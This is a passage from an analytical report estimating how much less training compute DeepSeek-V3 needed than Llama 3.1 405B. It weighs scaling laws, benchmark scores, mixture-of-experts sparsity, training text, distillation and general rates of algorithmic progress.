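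Other scaling laws give different answers. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another refit of the Chinchilla data, with a slightly higher irreducible loss. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, fitted a law to dense models that the chip company Cerebras had trained and tested on the Pile itself:

*L* = (*C* / 5.984 × 10^22)^−0.0737 + 0.5066

The table applies the same method to all four laws. The last column shows 11.5, the ratio of the two models' compute, divided by the compute factor equivalent to the gap (own calculation).

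| Scaling law | Irreducible share of Llama's predicted loss | What the 1.1 percent gap is worth in compute | V3's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla law | 93% | 2.7-fold | 4.2 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 96% | 4.0-fold | 2.9 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 97% | 5.3-fold | 2.2 |
| Dey and colleagues | 45% | 1.3-fold | 8.8 |

The three versions of the Chinchilla law imply that Llama's training had already removed nearly all of the loss that any model could remove, so lowering its loss by another 1 percent would take a lot more compute. Under Dey and colleagues' law, more than half of Llama's loss could still be removed, so the same reduction would take little extra compute.

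The law of Dey and colleagues suits this purpose better for two reasons. First, they used the Pile, whereas DeepMind trained and tested its models on a different collection of text, and irreducible loss depends on the text. Second, their law fits DeepSeek's own models much better. The larger test model, trained with about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, scored 0.658. V3 had 49 times as much compute and scored 0.548, which is 16.7 percent lower. For that increase in compute, Dey and colleagues' law predicts a fall of 16.5 percent, and the law of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts less than 6 percent (own calculation). A match this close must be partly luck, because both laws describe dense models and V3 may also have had better training text than the test model.

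This comparison extrapolates all four laws far beyond the range in which anyone tested them. Dey and colleagues' largest model used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Llama's training compute. The largest Chinchilla runs in the data had about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

Qwen2.5 72B shows a deeper problem with converting Pile scores into compute. It scored 0.638 on the Pile, 18 percent worse than Llama, after training with about a fifth of Llama's compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' law, that gap implies about 13,000 times less compute, and under Dey and colleagues' law, 44 times less (own calculation). Yet the same Qwen model beat Llama on MMLU-Pro and MATH in DeepSeek's tests. Alibaba's training text evidently resembles the Pile less than Meta's does. The training mixture can therefore shift a Pile score by far more than the 1.1 percent that separates V3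 from Llama, and nobody outside the two companies can correct for it.

A threefold advantage is therefore too low to rely on, and ninefold is the better estimate from the Pile. The Pile scores are firmer evidence than either estimate converted from them. They show that V3 predicts a broad range of mostly English text almost as well as Llama, which would be difficult to achieve by training for exam-style benchmarks.

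### The chat models

DeepSeek's tests of the chat models support its claim about the closed models reasonably well. They use the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level science | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
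| SimpleQA | recalling facts | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 86.1 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming, with written reasoning | 40.5 | 28.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

V3 is far ahead of Claude, GPT-4o and Llama in mathematics. Claude is better than V3 at science questions and at repairing software, and GPT-4o is better at answering factual questions. V3 matches or beats Llama on every test in the table.

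Part of that lead comes from reasoning examples that DeepSeek's R1 models generated for V3's post-training. When DeepSeek tested the effect of these examples on its older model, V2.5, the model's score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 on MATH-500 and from 31.1 to 37.4 on LiveCodeBench. If V3 gained as much, the examples account for about half of its lead over Llama on both tests (own calculation). They also roughly doubled the average length of V2.5's MATH-500 answers, from 769 to 1,510 tokens. Some of the chat model's advantage therefore comes from extra computation each time it answers, which training compute doesn't include.

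Two independent results are broadly consistent with DeepSeek's figures. On the day of the release, Willison reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that the programmer Paul Gauthier had tested a preview of V3 on his Aider Polyglot benchmark, in which a model edits code in several programming languages. V3 solved 48.4 percent of the tasks, close to the 49.6 percent that DeepSeek later published, and ranked second, behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In DeepSeek's tests, Llama solved 5.8 percent.

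For a broader comparison, Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. V3 scores 133.0 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.0. Among the closed models, the version of GPT-4o that DeepSeek tested scores 128.8 and the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3. The confidence intervals for V3 and Llama overlap, so the index is better evidence that V3 is at least as capable as Llama than that it is more capable.

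The index can't be used to measure how efficient V3's pretraining was, because a change of 4 points can evidently come from work that needs very little compute. When DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, its score rose by 4 points, to 137.1, although Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both versions. Converting V3's earlier 4-point lead over Llama 3.1 405B into compute therefore gives an estimate that is not credible. Llama 3.1 405B scores 3.6 points above Llama 3.1 70B and took 4.8 times the compute. At that rate, a 4-point lead would multiply V3's efficiency advantage by almost 6, making it nearly 70 times as efficient as Llama (own calculation).

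### Other dense models as yardsticks

The comparison so far has used one dense model. The table adds others from Epoch AI's data and shows each model's training compute divided by V3's (own calculation). Alibaba released Qwen2 72B three months before Qwen2.5.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3's compute | Index score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 | 133.0 | 129.4–139.0 |
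| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 | 129.0 | 126.6–132.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 | 129.1 | 123.8–133.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9 × 10^24 | 2.1 | 127.5 | 125.2–131.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.4 | 122.5 | 120.4–126.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 125.4 | 122.2–128.7 |

Qwen2.5 72B has the same index score as Llama 3.1 405B but used a fifth of the compute. V3's saving is a factor of 2.4 when measured against Qwen, compared with 11.5 against Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in the same month as V3, gives a factor of 2.1 and scores 1.5 points below Llama 3.1 405B. The choice of dense model affects the result about as much as the choice of scaling law, so it matters whether Llama 3.1 405B was inefficient for its time.

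The factors of 2.1 and 2.4 are lower bounds if the index correctly ranks V3 as the more capable model. Each of these smaller dense models used more compute than V3 and scored lower. Llama 3 70B is clearly weaker, with an interval that ends well below the start of V3's. Qwen2 72B used almost the same compute as V3 but scored 7.6 points lower, and its interval doesn't overlap with V3's either.

Index scores also don't show a large difference in factual knowledge. In DeepSeek's tests of base models, Qwen2.5 72B answered 71.9 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with about 83 percent for both V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and it was far behind both on NaturalQuestions and in predicting the Pile. A smaller dense model like Qwen can match Llama on exams and mathematics but did not match its factual knowledge, while V3 matches it on both. Qwen is the fairer dense alternative for someone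 who mainly wants a model that does well on exam questions, and the saving is then at least about twofold, but if they also need the broad knowledge of the largest dense models, Llama 3.1 405B is the closer match and the saving is about tenfold.

Microsoft's Phi-4, also released in December 2024, shows why none of these ratios should be given too much weight. It scored 131.0 on the index, within V3's confidence interval, and was trained with 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same reasoning, this dense model would be more than three times as efficient as V3 (own calculation). Much of Phi-4's score probably comes from synthetic training text written by larger models, whose training compute is not included in its total.

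## Separating the causes of the saving

V3 used 11.5 times less training compute than Llama 3.1 405B. FP8 and DeepSeek's communication software did not contribute to that reduction, because they change only the speed of the chips. The four possible causes are sparsity (using only a few of many experts for each token), other changes to the design and training method, the training text, and distillation. Their effects multiply, so if sparsity alone saved a factor of 4, the other three together would have to save a factor of about 2.9.

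DeepSeek and Meta differed in all of these respects, so comparing the two models alone cannot show how much each difference contributed to the factor of 11.5. That evidence has to come from smaller experiments in which one developer trains two models that differ in a single respect.

### Why unused parameters lower the prediction error

Storing 14,848 experts helps because the model can keep different information in different experts, even though an expert that isn't used on a token contributes nothing to predicting the next one. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) formalises this benefit in a theoretical result for the simplest kind of learning, memorising arbitrary facts.

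Suppose a model has to memorise *n* unrelated yes-or-no answers.

1. There are 2^*n* possible sets of answers. A model with *W* parameters of *c* bits each can take at most 2^(*cW*) different forms, so it needs at least *n*/*c* parameters to be able to store any set. A dense model uses all of them for every question.
2. A sparse model with *K* experts can send about *n*/*K* of the questions to each expert. Each expert then needs room only for its own share.
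3. The sparse model still stores about *n* parameters in total, but it uses only about *n*/*K* + *Km* of them for any one question, where *m* is the length of the vectors and *Km* is the cost of choosing the expert.

With a billion answers, vectors of length 1,000 and 1,000 experts, the mixture-of-experts model has about 2 million active parameters, compared with a billion in the dense model (own calculation, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors). Real text is not a list of unrelated facts, so in practice the saving is far smaller.

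Sparsity also changes the best use of a fixed compute budget. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained sparse models of many sizes at Apple and found that, as sparsity increased, the best model for a given budget had more total parameters and fewer active ones. Fewer active parameters mean less compute per token, so the same budget covers more training text. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to more than 280 training runs and calculated the best division of a budget of 10^22 FLOP. Their models send each token to one expert per layer.

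| Experts per layer | Best number of active parameters | Best number of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion |
| 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion |
| 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 3.3 times as many tokens as Meta's formula implies is ideal for a dense model with the same compute budget. The ideal number should be higher for a sparse model, but the sources disagree about how much. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that a model with 32 experts should have 2.6 times as many tokens as a dense model at 10^20 FLOP, but only 1.5 times as many at 10^22. A similar study by researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group implies about twice as many at V3's budget. V3 therefore probably had at least one and a half times the ideal amount of text (own calculation), so the factor of 11.5 understates the saving that its design could deliver.

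### Controlled comparisons of sparse and dense models

DeepSeek had measured the effect of sparsity itself a year before V3. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) compares a sparse model with 16.4 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters with DeepSeek's dense model of 6.9 billion parameters. The two performed about equally well overall, but the sparse model needed 40.5 percent of the computation, or about 2.5 times less. It was strong at predicting the Pile and recalling facts, but scored 40.6 percent on the Chinese exam questions in C-Eval, compared with 45.0 percent for the dense model. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to the sparse model's smaller attention layers, which had 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 2.5 billion in the dense model.

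*OLMoE* (2024) reports a stricter comparison of a sparse and a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Both were trained on 130 billion tokens and differed only where the expert layers required it. The sparse model reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens, and so with about a third of the FLOP. Earlier studies cited in the paper found savings of 2 to 4 times.

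These models were much less sparse than V3. DeepSeekMoE used 17 percent of its parameters for each token, whereas V3 uses 5.5 percent (own calculation). The best evidence for designs like V3's comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), for which Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained over 300 models to measure how much compute a dense model needs to match a sparse one. They call the ratio of the dense model's compute to the sparse model's "efficiency leverage", which is a compute multiplier for sparsity alone.

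The main experiment kept the computation per token fixed and varied the number of experts in each layer from 2 to 256. It used learning rates and batch sizes chosen beforehand for sparse and dense models separately, because settings that suit one can handicap the other. At every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the sparsest design tested had the lowest prediction error.

They then tested the result on a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. After training, their prediction errors differed by about 0.01, and on a large set of benchmarks the sparse model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. The dense model used more than 7 times as much compute as the sparse one. Ling-mini-beta activated 4.9 percent of its parameters, close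 to V3's share, so this is the most relevant single measurement of how much compute sparsity can save.

Tian and colleagues also tested several design choices that V3 shares. One shared expert per layer worked best for large runs, and making the first two or three of 60 layers dense did little harm. The size of the experts mattered more. Performance declined when experts were too large, because the model had few combinations to choose from, and also when they were too small. The best ratio of twice the vector length to the expert's width was between 8 and 12, and V3's is 7.

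### Extending the results to V3

Tian and colleagues summarise their experiments in a formula for the compute multiplier, which simplifies to

(*A* + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log *C* − 0.117 log *G* + 0.0167 (log *G*)²)

where *A* is the share of a layer's experts that work on a token, *C* is training compute and *G* is the ratio that describes expert size. Logarithms to base 10 for *C* and base 2 for *G* reproduce the paper's own predictions. V3 uses 9 of 257 experts, so *A* is 0.035, and *G* is 7. At a budget of 10^22 FLOP, the exponent comes to −0.64 and the multiplier to 6.7 (own calculation).

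The multiplier rises with compute. At V3's actual budget of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives about 12, which would explain the whole difference from Llama. That figure deserves little trust because the runs used to derive the formula used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Even Ling-mini-beta used only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of V3's compute (own calculation).

Researchers also disagree about whether the benefit of sparsity grows with scale. Ludziejewski and colleagues, like Tian and colleagues, found larger savings at larger compute budgets. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity lowered the prediction error by about the same amount at each budget they tested. In 2022, Clark and colleagues had concluded that sparse models lose their advantage beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the study's use of the same amount of training text for every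 model, since sparse models need more text than dense ones.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on one of its models, allows a partial check of the formula of Tian and colleagues. Moonshot trained small models that each used 8 routed experts per token, chosen from pools of different sizes. To reach the same prediction error, a model with 384 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than one with 64, and 1.15 times less than one with 256, the number in V3. Going from 64 experts to 256 therefore reduced compute by a factor of 1.47. The formula gives a factor of about 1.9 for the same step at 10^21 FLOP (own calculation), so it may overstate the benefit. Moonshot did not train a dense model for comparison, so its results cannot show the total saving.

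*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also reports that greater sparsity lowered the best achievable prediction error at all five budgets tested.

### The geometric-mean rule

Practitioners often use a much simpler estimate. They multiply a sparse model's active and total parameters and take the square root, which is supposed to give the size of a dense model that would perform equally well after training on the same text. For V3 (own calculation):

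- dense-equivalent size: √(37 billion × 671 billion) ≈ 158 billion parameters
- saving from sparsity: 158 ÷ 37 ≈ 4.3
- left for all other causes: 11.5 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 2.7

The rule is a rough compromise that has not been fitted to V3-sized models. A sparse model should perform better than a dense one with the same active parameters and no better than a dense one with the same total. The geometric mean is halfway between those limits on a logarithmic scale, but the true value could lie elsewhere between them. The rule also leaves out the compute budget, the size of the experts and the amount of text, all of which affected the results of Tian and colleagues.

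The rule works well for DeepSeekMoE, giving a dense equivalent of 6.8 billion parameters when the matching dense model had 6.9 billion. For Ling-mini-beta, it gives 3.9 billion when the matching dense model had 6.1 billion, so it underestimates the saving by a factor of 1.6. If it is wrong by the same factor for V3, which is almost as sparse, sparsity reduced V3's training compute by a factor of 6.7 rather than 4.3 (own calculation).

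Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar number by a different method. They first estimated V3's advantage over Llama at a factor of about 11, based on GPU-hours, but did not credit all of it to the experts because the chips differed and there were other improvements. For the effect of experts alone, they preferred a factor of 7, from a test of Google's Switch Transformer. The agreement with the other estimates may be a coincidence, because Switch Transformer is an early sparse model with a different routing scheme and the dense model in the test had only about 200 million parameters.

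The table shows what each estimate leaves for the other causes (own calculation).

| Basis of the estimate | Saving from sparsity | Left for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMoE*, direct comparison | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Geometric-mean rule | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Tian and colleagues' formula at 10^22 FLOP | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 7 | 1.6 |
| Tian and colleagues' formula at V3's budget | 12 | about 1 |

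The lowest estimate comes from a much less sparse model and the highest from an extreme extrapolation, so sparsity probably cut DeepSeek's training compute by a factor of about 4 to 7. That is more than half of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. Other causes could account for less than the table suggests, because the formula measures savings at equal prediction error. Measured that way on the Pile, V3's compute advantage over Llama was only a factor of about 9. If sparsity contributed a factor of 6.7, a factor of only 1.3 would remain for everything else.

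### Recall and reasoning

Several experiments suggest that sparsity helps with some tasks more than others, so a single dense-equivalent size may be misleading. Jelassi and colleagues trained sparse and dense models on 65 billion tokens and compared models with the same total number of parameters. The sparse models, which had far fewer active parameters, roughly matched the dense ones on factual questions but did worse on mathematics and common-sense questions.

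Jelassi and colleagues tested the same contrast on artificial tasks. Sparse models memorised a large phone book as well as dense models of the same total size. Adding experts did not help models find the shortest path through a network of points, but making a dense model wider did. The researchers also proved that, for some network problems of this kind, a one-layer model whose vectors are too short will fail however many experts it has, because it has to combine information about many connections at once.

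V3's results fit the first half of this pattern, since it recalls facts about as well as Llama does while using far fewer active parameters. But its base model also leads Llama by a wide margin in mathematics and programming, where sparsity should help least. Those leads probably come from something other than sparsity, most likely the training text.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed, however. The sparse Ling-mini-beta scored lower than its dense counterpart on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 to 48.0), but higher on the MATH competition problems (29.8 to 23.7). Abnar and colleagues found that among models with the same prediction error, the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension. V3 scored below Llama on the reading test RACE-High, which seems to fit this finding, but Ling-mini-beta beat its dense counterpart on the same test.

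A sparse model may be weaker at reasoning because it does less computation for each token. Letting the model write out its reasoning adds computation, and Abnar and colleagues found that this helped sparse models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. A developer can therefore recover part of the loss after training, but the user then pays for longer answers.

### What sparsity costs in memory and communication

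The factor of 4 to 7 is a saving in FLOP, and the saving in chip time is usually smaller. The sparse model in *OLMoE* needed a third of the dense model's FLOP but about half of its training time, because each chip processed fewer tokens per second. Du, Gunter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training* that comparisons based on FLOP favour sparse models because they ignore communication. When they compared models by the time each training step took, at three sizes from 6.4 to 29.6 billion parameters, the sparse models still came out ahead. DeepSeek needed FP8 and its work on communication to turn almost all of the FLOP saving into a saving in GPU-hours.

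Memory is the harder limit. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for models that must run within a given amount of memory. For a training budget of 10^24 FLOP, the best choice was a dense model on a single 80-gigabyte H100 and a model with 16 experts on a machine with eight H100s. A developer who wants others to be able to run a model on modest hardware may therefore have good reason to choose a dense design and accept the higher training compute.

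Sparse models can outperform dense ones even under a memory limit if the developer trains them on enough text. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained dense and sparse models with 1.1 billion total parameters each, using equal compute, and the sparse models with 2 and 4 experts reached a lower prediction error than the dense model. They had fewer active parameters, so they could train on more tokens with the same compute.

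A developer also cannot add experts indefinitely. According to the review *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), more experts mean more routing work, more weights to load from memory and smaller matrix multiplications. Once each expert receives too few tokens per training step, the FLOP saving no longer shortens training. Moonshot cited the added complexity when it stopped at 384 experts for Kimi K2, although its experiments showed that more would have lowered prediction error further.

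### Load balancing, multi-token prediction and attention

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives results from separate tests of two of V3's other innovations. The table shows the results for the larger test model, which has 229 billion total parameters. Each pair of columns comes from a separate experiment.

| Benchmark | Without multi-token prediction | With it | Penalty for uneven loads | Bias method |
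|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.652 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 72.3 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 38.6 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 39.6 |

Both innovations improved the mathematics scores by a few points and slightly lowered the MMLU score. DeepSeek reports one run of each kind, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

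The gains in text prediction were small when measured in compute. Under the scaling law that Dey and colleagues fitted to the Pile, the bias method's improvement from 0.656 to 0.652 is equivalent to using about 13 percent more compute, and the improvement from multi-token prediction is equivalent to using about 3 percent more (own calculation). Multi-token prediction added about 4 percent to V3's training compute, so by this measure it saved roughly as much compute as it used. Its benefits are better benchmark scores and faster text generation.

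The gain from load balancing is also part of the gain from sparsity, because it makes the experts work better and a dense model has no loads to balance. DeepSeek traced the improvement to how strictly each method enforces balance. The usual penalty pushes the model to spread the tokens of each text evenly over the experts, which makes it difficult for an expert to specialise in, say, program code. The bias method requires balance only over a whole batch. When DeepSeek applied the penalty over whole batches instead, a small model reached a prediction error of 2.253, the same as with the bias method, compared with 2.258 for the usual penalty.

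V3's attention design, multi-head latent attention, contributed even less to the saving in training compute, because it shrinks a cache that training does not need. The cache holds certain vectors for every earlier token so that the model does not have to recalculate them when it generates text. With V3's 128 heads, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version of 512 numbers and another 64 that encode the token's position, about 57 times fewer in total (own calculation). This makes the finished model cheaper to run, especially with long texts.

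*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that older ways of shrinking the memory store reduced the number of separately stored heads, and the models performed worse than with standard attention. DeepSeek reports that its compressed version performs comparably to the standard one. For training, this shows at most that V3's small memory store did not weaken the model.

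Nobody has published a full breakdown of the remaining changes. Barnett left it to future research to determine how much each of V3's innovations contributed. Developers often report only a combined figure. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in 2026, it said training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company credited this gain to the combination of two new attention designs, greater sparsity, and better training and data recipes.

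### The training text

For V3, DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and programming in the training text compared with V2, added more languages and removed more repetition. It did not publish the proportions or the text. Meta also kept its text private, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the proportions: about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent program code and 8 percent multilingual text. To isolate the effect of the training data, someone would have to train V3's design on Meta's text or Llama's design on DeepSeek's. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cannot account for differences in training data.

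Training text can affect a model's performance even when the model stays the same. Moonshot continued training an early version of Kimi K2 on a set of encyclopedia articles in three ways, with about the same amount of training each time. After ten passes over the original articles, the model correctly answered 23.8 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. It scored 27.4 percent after ten passes over a single version rewritten by another language model, and 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions.

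Comparing V3 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B gives a rough idea of how much of V3's saving could come from causes other than sparsity. Qwen has no experts, so its 4.9-fold saving over Llama at the same score on Epoch AI's capabilities index must come from its text, its training method and its smaller size. On tests of this kind, causes other than sparsity could therefore explain a factor of about 5 in V3's saving. That leaves a factor of at least 2.4 for sparsity together with the other differences between V3 and Qwen (own calculation).

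That is almost the reverse of the split that the controlled experiments suggest. Both can hold because the index consists largely of exam questions, mathematics and programming, where a developer can raise scores by choosing better training text. Qwen's better text did not make up for its smaller size in recalling facts or predicting the Pile. Sparsity probably explains most of why V3 matches Llama's breadth of knowledge with a tenth of the compute, while the training text explains more of its lead in mathematics and programming.

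### Distillation and whose compute it uses

The distillation from R1 that DeepSeek disclosed took place in post-training, so it improved the chat model but did not affect the base model. R1 therefore did not affect the comparison of base models.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both compete with DeepSeek, have accused it of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI did so in January 2025, shortly after R1's release, but did not publish its evidence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) mentions a more recent accusation by Anthropic against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic made that accusation more than a year after V3's release, and Epoch AI does not connect it with V3. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many answers from OpenAI's models were in V3's pretraining text, and there is no public evidence that distillation from a competitor's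 model made a significant difference to V3's base model.

Distillation could in principle have a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that it lets a developer reach a broad set of capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less, but calls the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, the effect was equivalent to several times more pretraining compute on a test of PhD-level science and more than a hundred times more on competition mathematics. This difference suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others. For a broader measure, Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with 6 times fewer training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so the factor of 6 is an upper limit on distillation's effect.

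Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining text. But distillation works less well for smaller student models. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, but V3's base model does not have this weakness.

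Whether a saving from distillation counts as efficiency depends on how much of the compute used to train the teacher, the model that writes the examples, is included. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. If V3 had depended on a teacher of that size, their combined compute would have been about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Llama's (own calculation). Attributing all of that to V3 would be unreasonable, because OpenAI trained its models for its own customers and would have used the compute anyway. But leaving out the teacher's compute would also mislead readers who want to know how much it takes to reach V3's level without a stronger model to learn from.

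A company estimating what a comparable model would cost it today needs to count only the price of the teacher model's outputs, because the teacher already exists. A government assessing whether a developer could reach the same level without access to foreign models also has to count the teacher's training. V3's known teachers were DeepSeek's own models.

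## Comparing the gain with the general rate of progress

Training methods improve every year, so some of V3's saving over Llama 3.1 405B would have happened without DeepSeek's work. The size of that share depends on how fast efficiency was already improving and whether Llama is a suitable baseline.

### Why two models do not give a rate

If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year, a model released *t* months later needs *g*^(*t*/12) times less compute to reach the same capability. V3 used 11.5 times less compute than Llama and came out five months later, which implies improvement by a factor of 11.5^(12/5), or about 350, a year. Credible estimates of the general rate are far lower. The table shows the reduction in compute that several rates would produce (own calculation).

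| Efficiency gain per year | Gain in five months | Time needed for an 11.5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 times | 27 months |
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 21 months |
| 6 times | 2.1 times | 16 months |
| 16 times | 3.2 times | 11 months |
| 60 times | 5.5 times | 7 months |

Ordinary progress of 3- to 6-fold a year leaves a factor of roughly 5 to 7 unexplained. Either DeepSeek broke with the trend, Llama was inefficient for its date, or the two models are not equally capable. Unequal capability explains little, since V3 does at least as well as Llama on most tests. Even the threefold gain estimated from text prediction, which is probably too low, would imply 14-fold progress a year (own calculation).

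Other pairs of models give even stranger rates. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 72B two months after Llama 3.1 405B, and it matched the older model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index with a fifth of the compute, which is a rate of about 14,000 times a year (own calculation). The rate can also be negative. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum post, compares Gopher, a model family from 2021, with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023. Gopher reached the same scores on HellaSwag with roughly ten times less compute, although it was two years older and its developers had not used distillation. According to the post, no algorithm in the Gopher paper obviously accounts for this. The training text is a likely cause, because both newer families were trained on the Pile.

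A tenfold difference between two developers can therefore exist without any progress over time. Much of the difference between V3 and Llama 3.1 came from a design that predates both models. DeepSeek published its expert layers in January 2024, six months before Meta released Llama 3.1. If sparsity saved a factor of 4 to 7, everything else accounts for a factor of 1.6 to 2.9 (own calculation), which is close to what five months of progress would yield at ordinary rates. The match is rough because the sparsity estimate rests on much smaller models, but it suggests that V3's gain over Llama combined one large step, the sparse design Meta had decided against, with fairly normal progress.

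### How researchers estimate the rate

A proper estimate requires many models from many dates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a scaling law in which the same parameters and tokens count for more each year. This separates the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. The compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 (own calculation). The estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before most of the methods in V3 were in wide use.

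*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead. Individual benchmarks are of little use over long periods, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. The paper therefore assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and models each score as an S-shaped function of the difference between the two. This puts models on a common scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, and Epoch AI's capabilities index is based on the same method. Efficiency on this scale improved about sixfold a year. This figure should be higher than the one for pretraining, because benchmark scores also reflect post-training, distillation and any tuning of models to the tests.

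A third method measures how quickly developers catch up to existing models. For each level of capability, it fits a line to the training compute and release dates of the models that reached that level with less compute than any model before them. An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average. This rate is useful for estimating how soon others can reproduce an existing model. It is less useful for estimating how fast the best methods improve, because later developers can learn from earlier models' outputs and already know that the goal is achievable.

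All three methods assume, at least roughly, that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every size of run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Their small experiments and the published literature could explain less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. However, they also found that the advantage of transformers over older recurrent networks grew with compute. Extrapolating this trend to large runs raised the explained gain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

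The reason is visible in the scaling laws. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as *C*^−*p* with an old method and as *C*^−*q* with a new one, where *C* is training compute. To match a new model trained with *C*, the old method needs a multiple of that compute proportional to

*C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

If *q* is larger than *p*, the multiple grows with compute (own derivation). Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, with mixture-of-experts models saving a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. In this example, anyone who measured the gain each year as training runs grew would record steady progress even though the method had not changed.

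The measured gain depends on the compute budget at which old and new methods are compared. In a second invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the new methods at the old budget of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies are based on the first kind of calculation.

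The factor of 11.5 therefore applies to training runs of about V3's size. A university group training a small model should expect a smaller gain from the same design.

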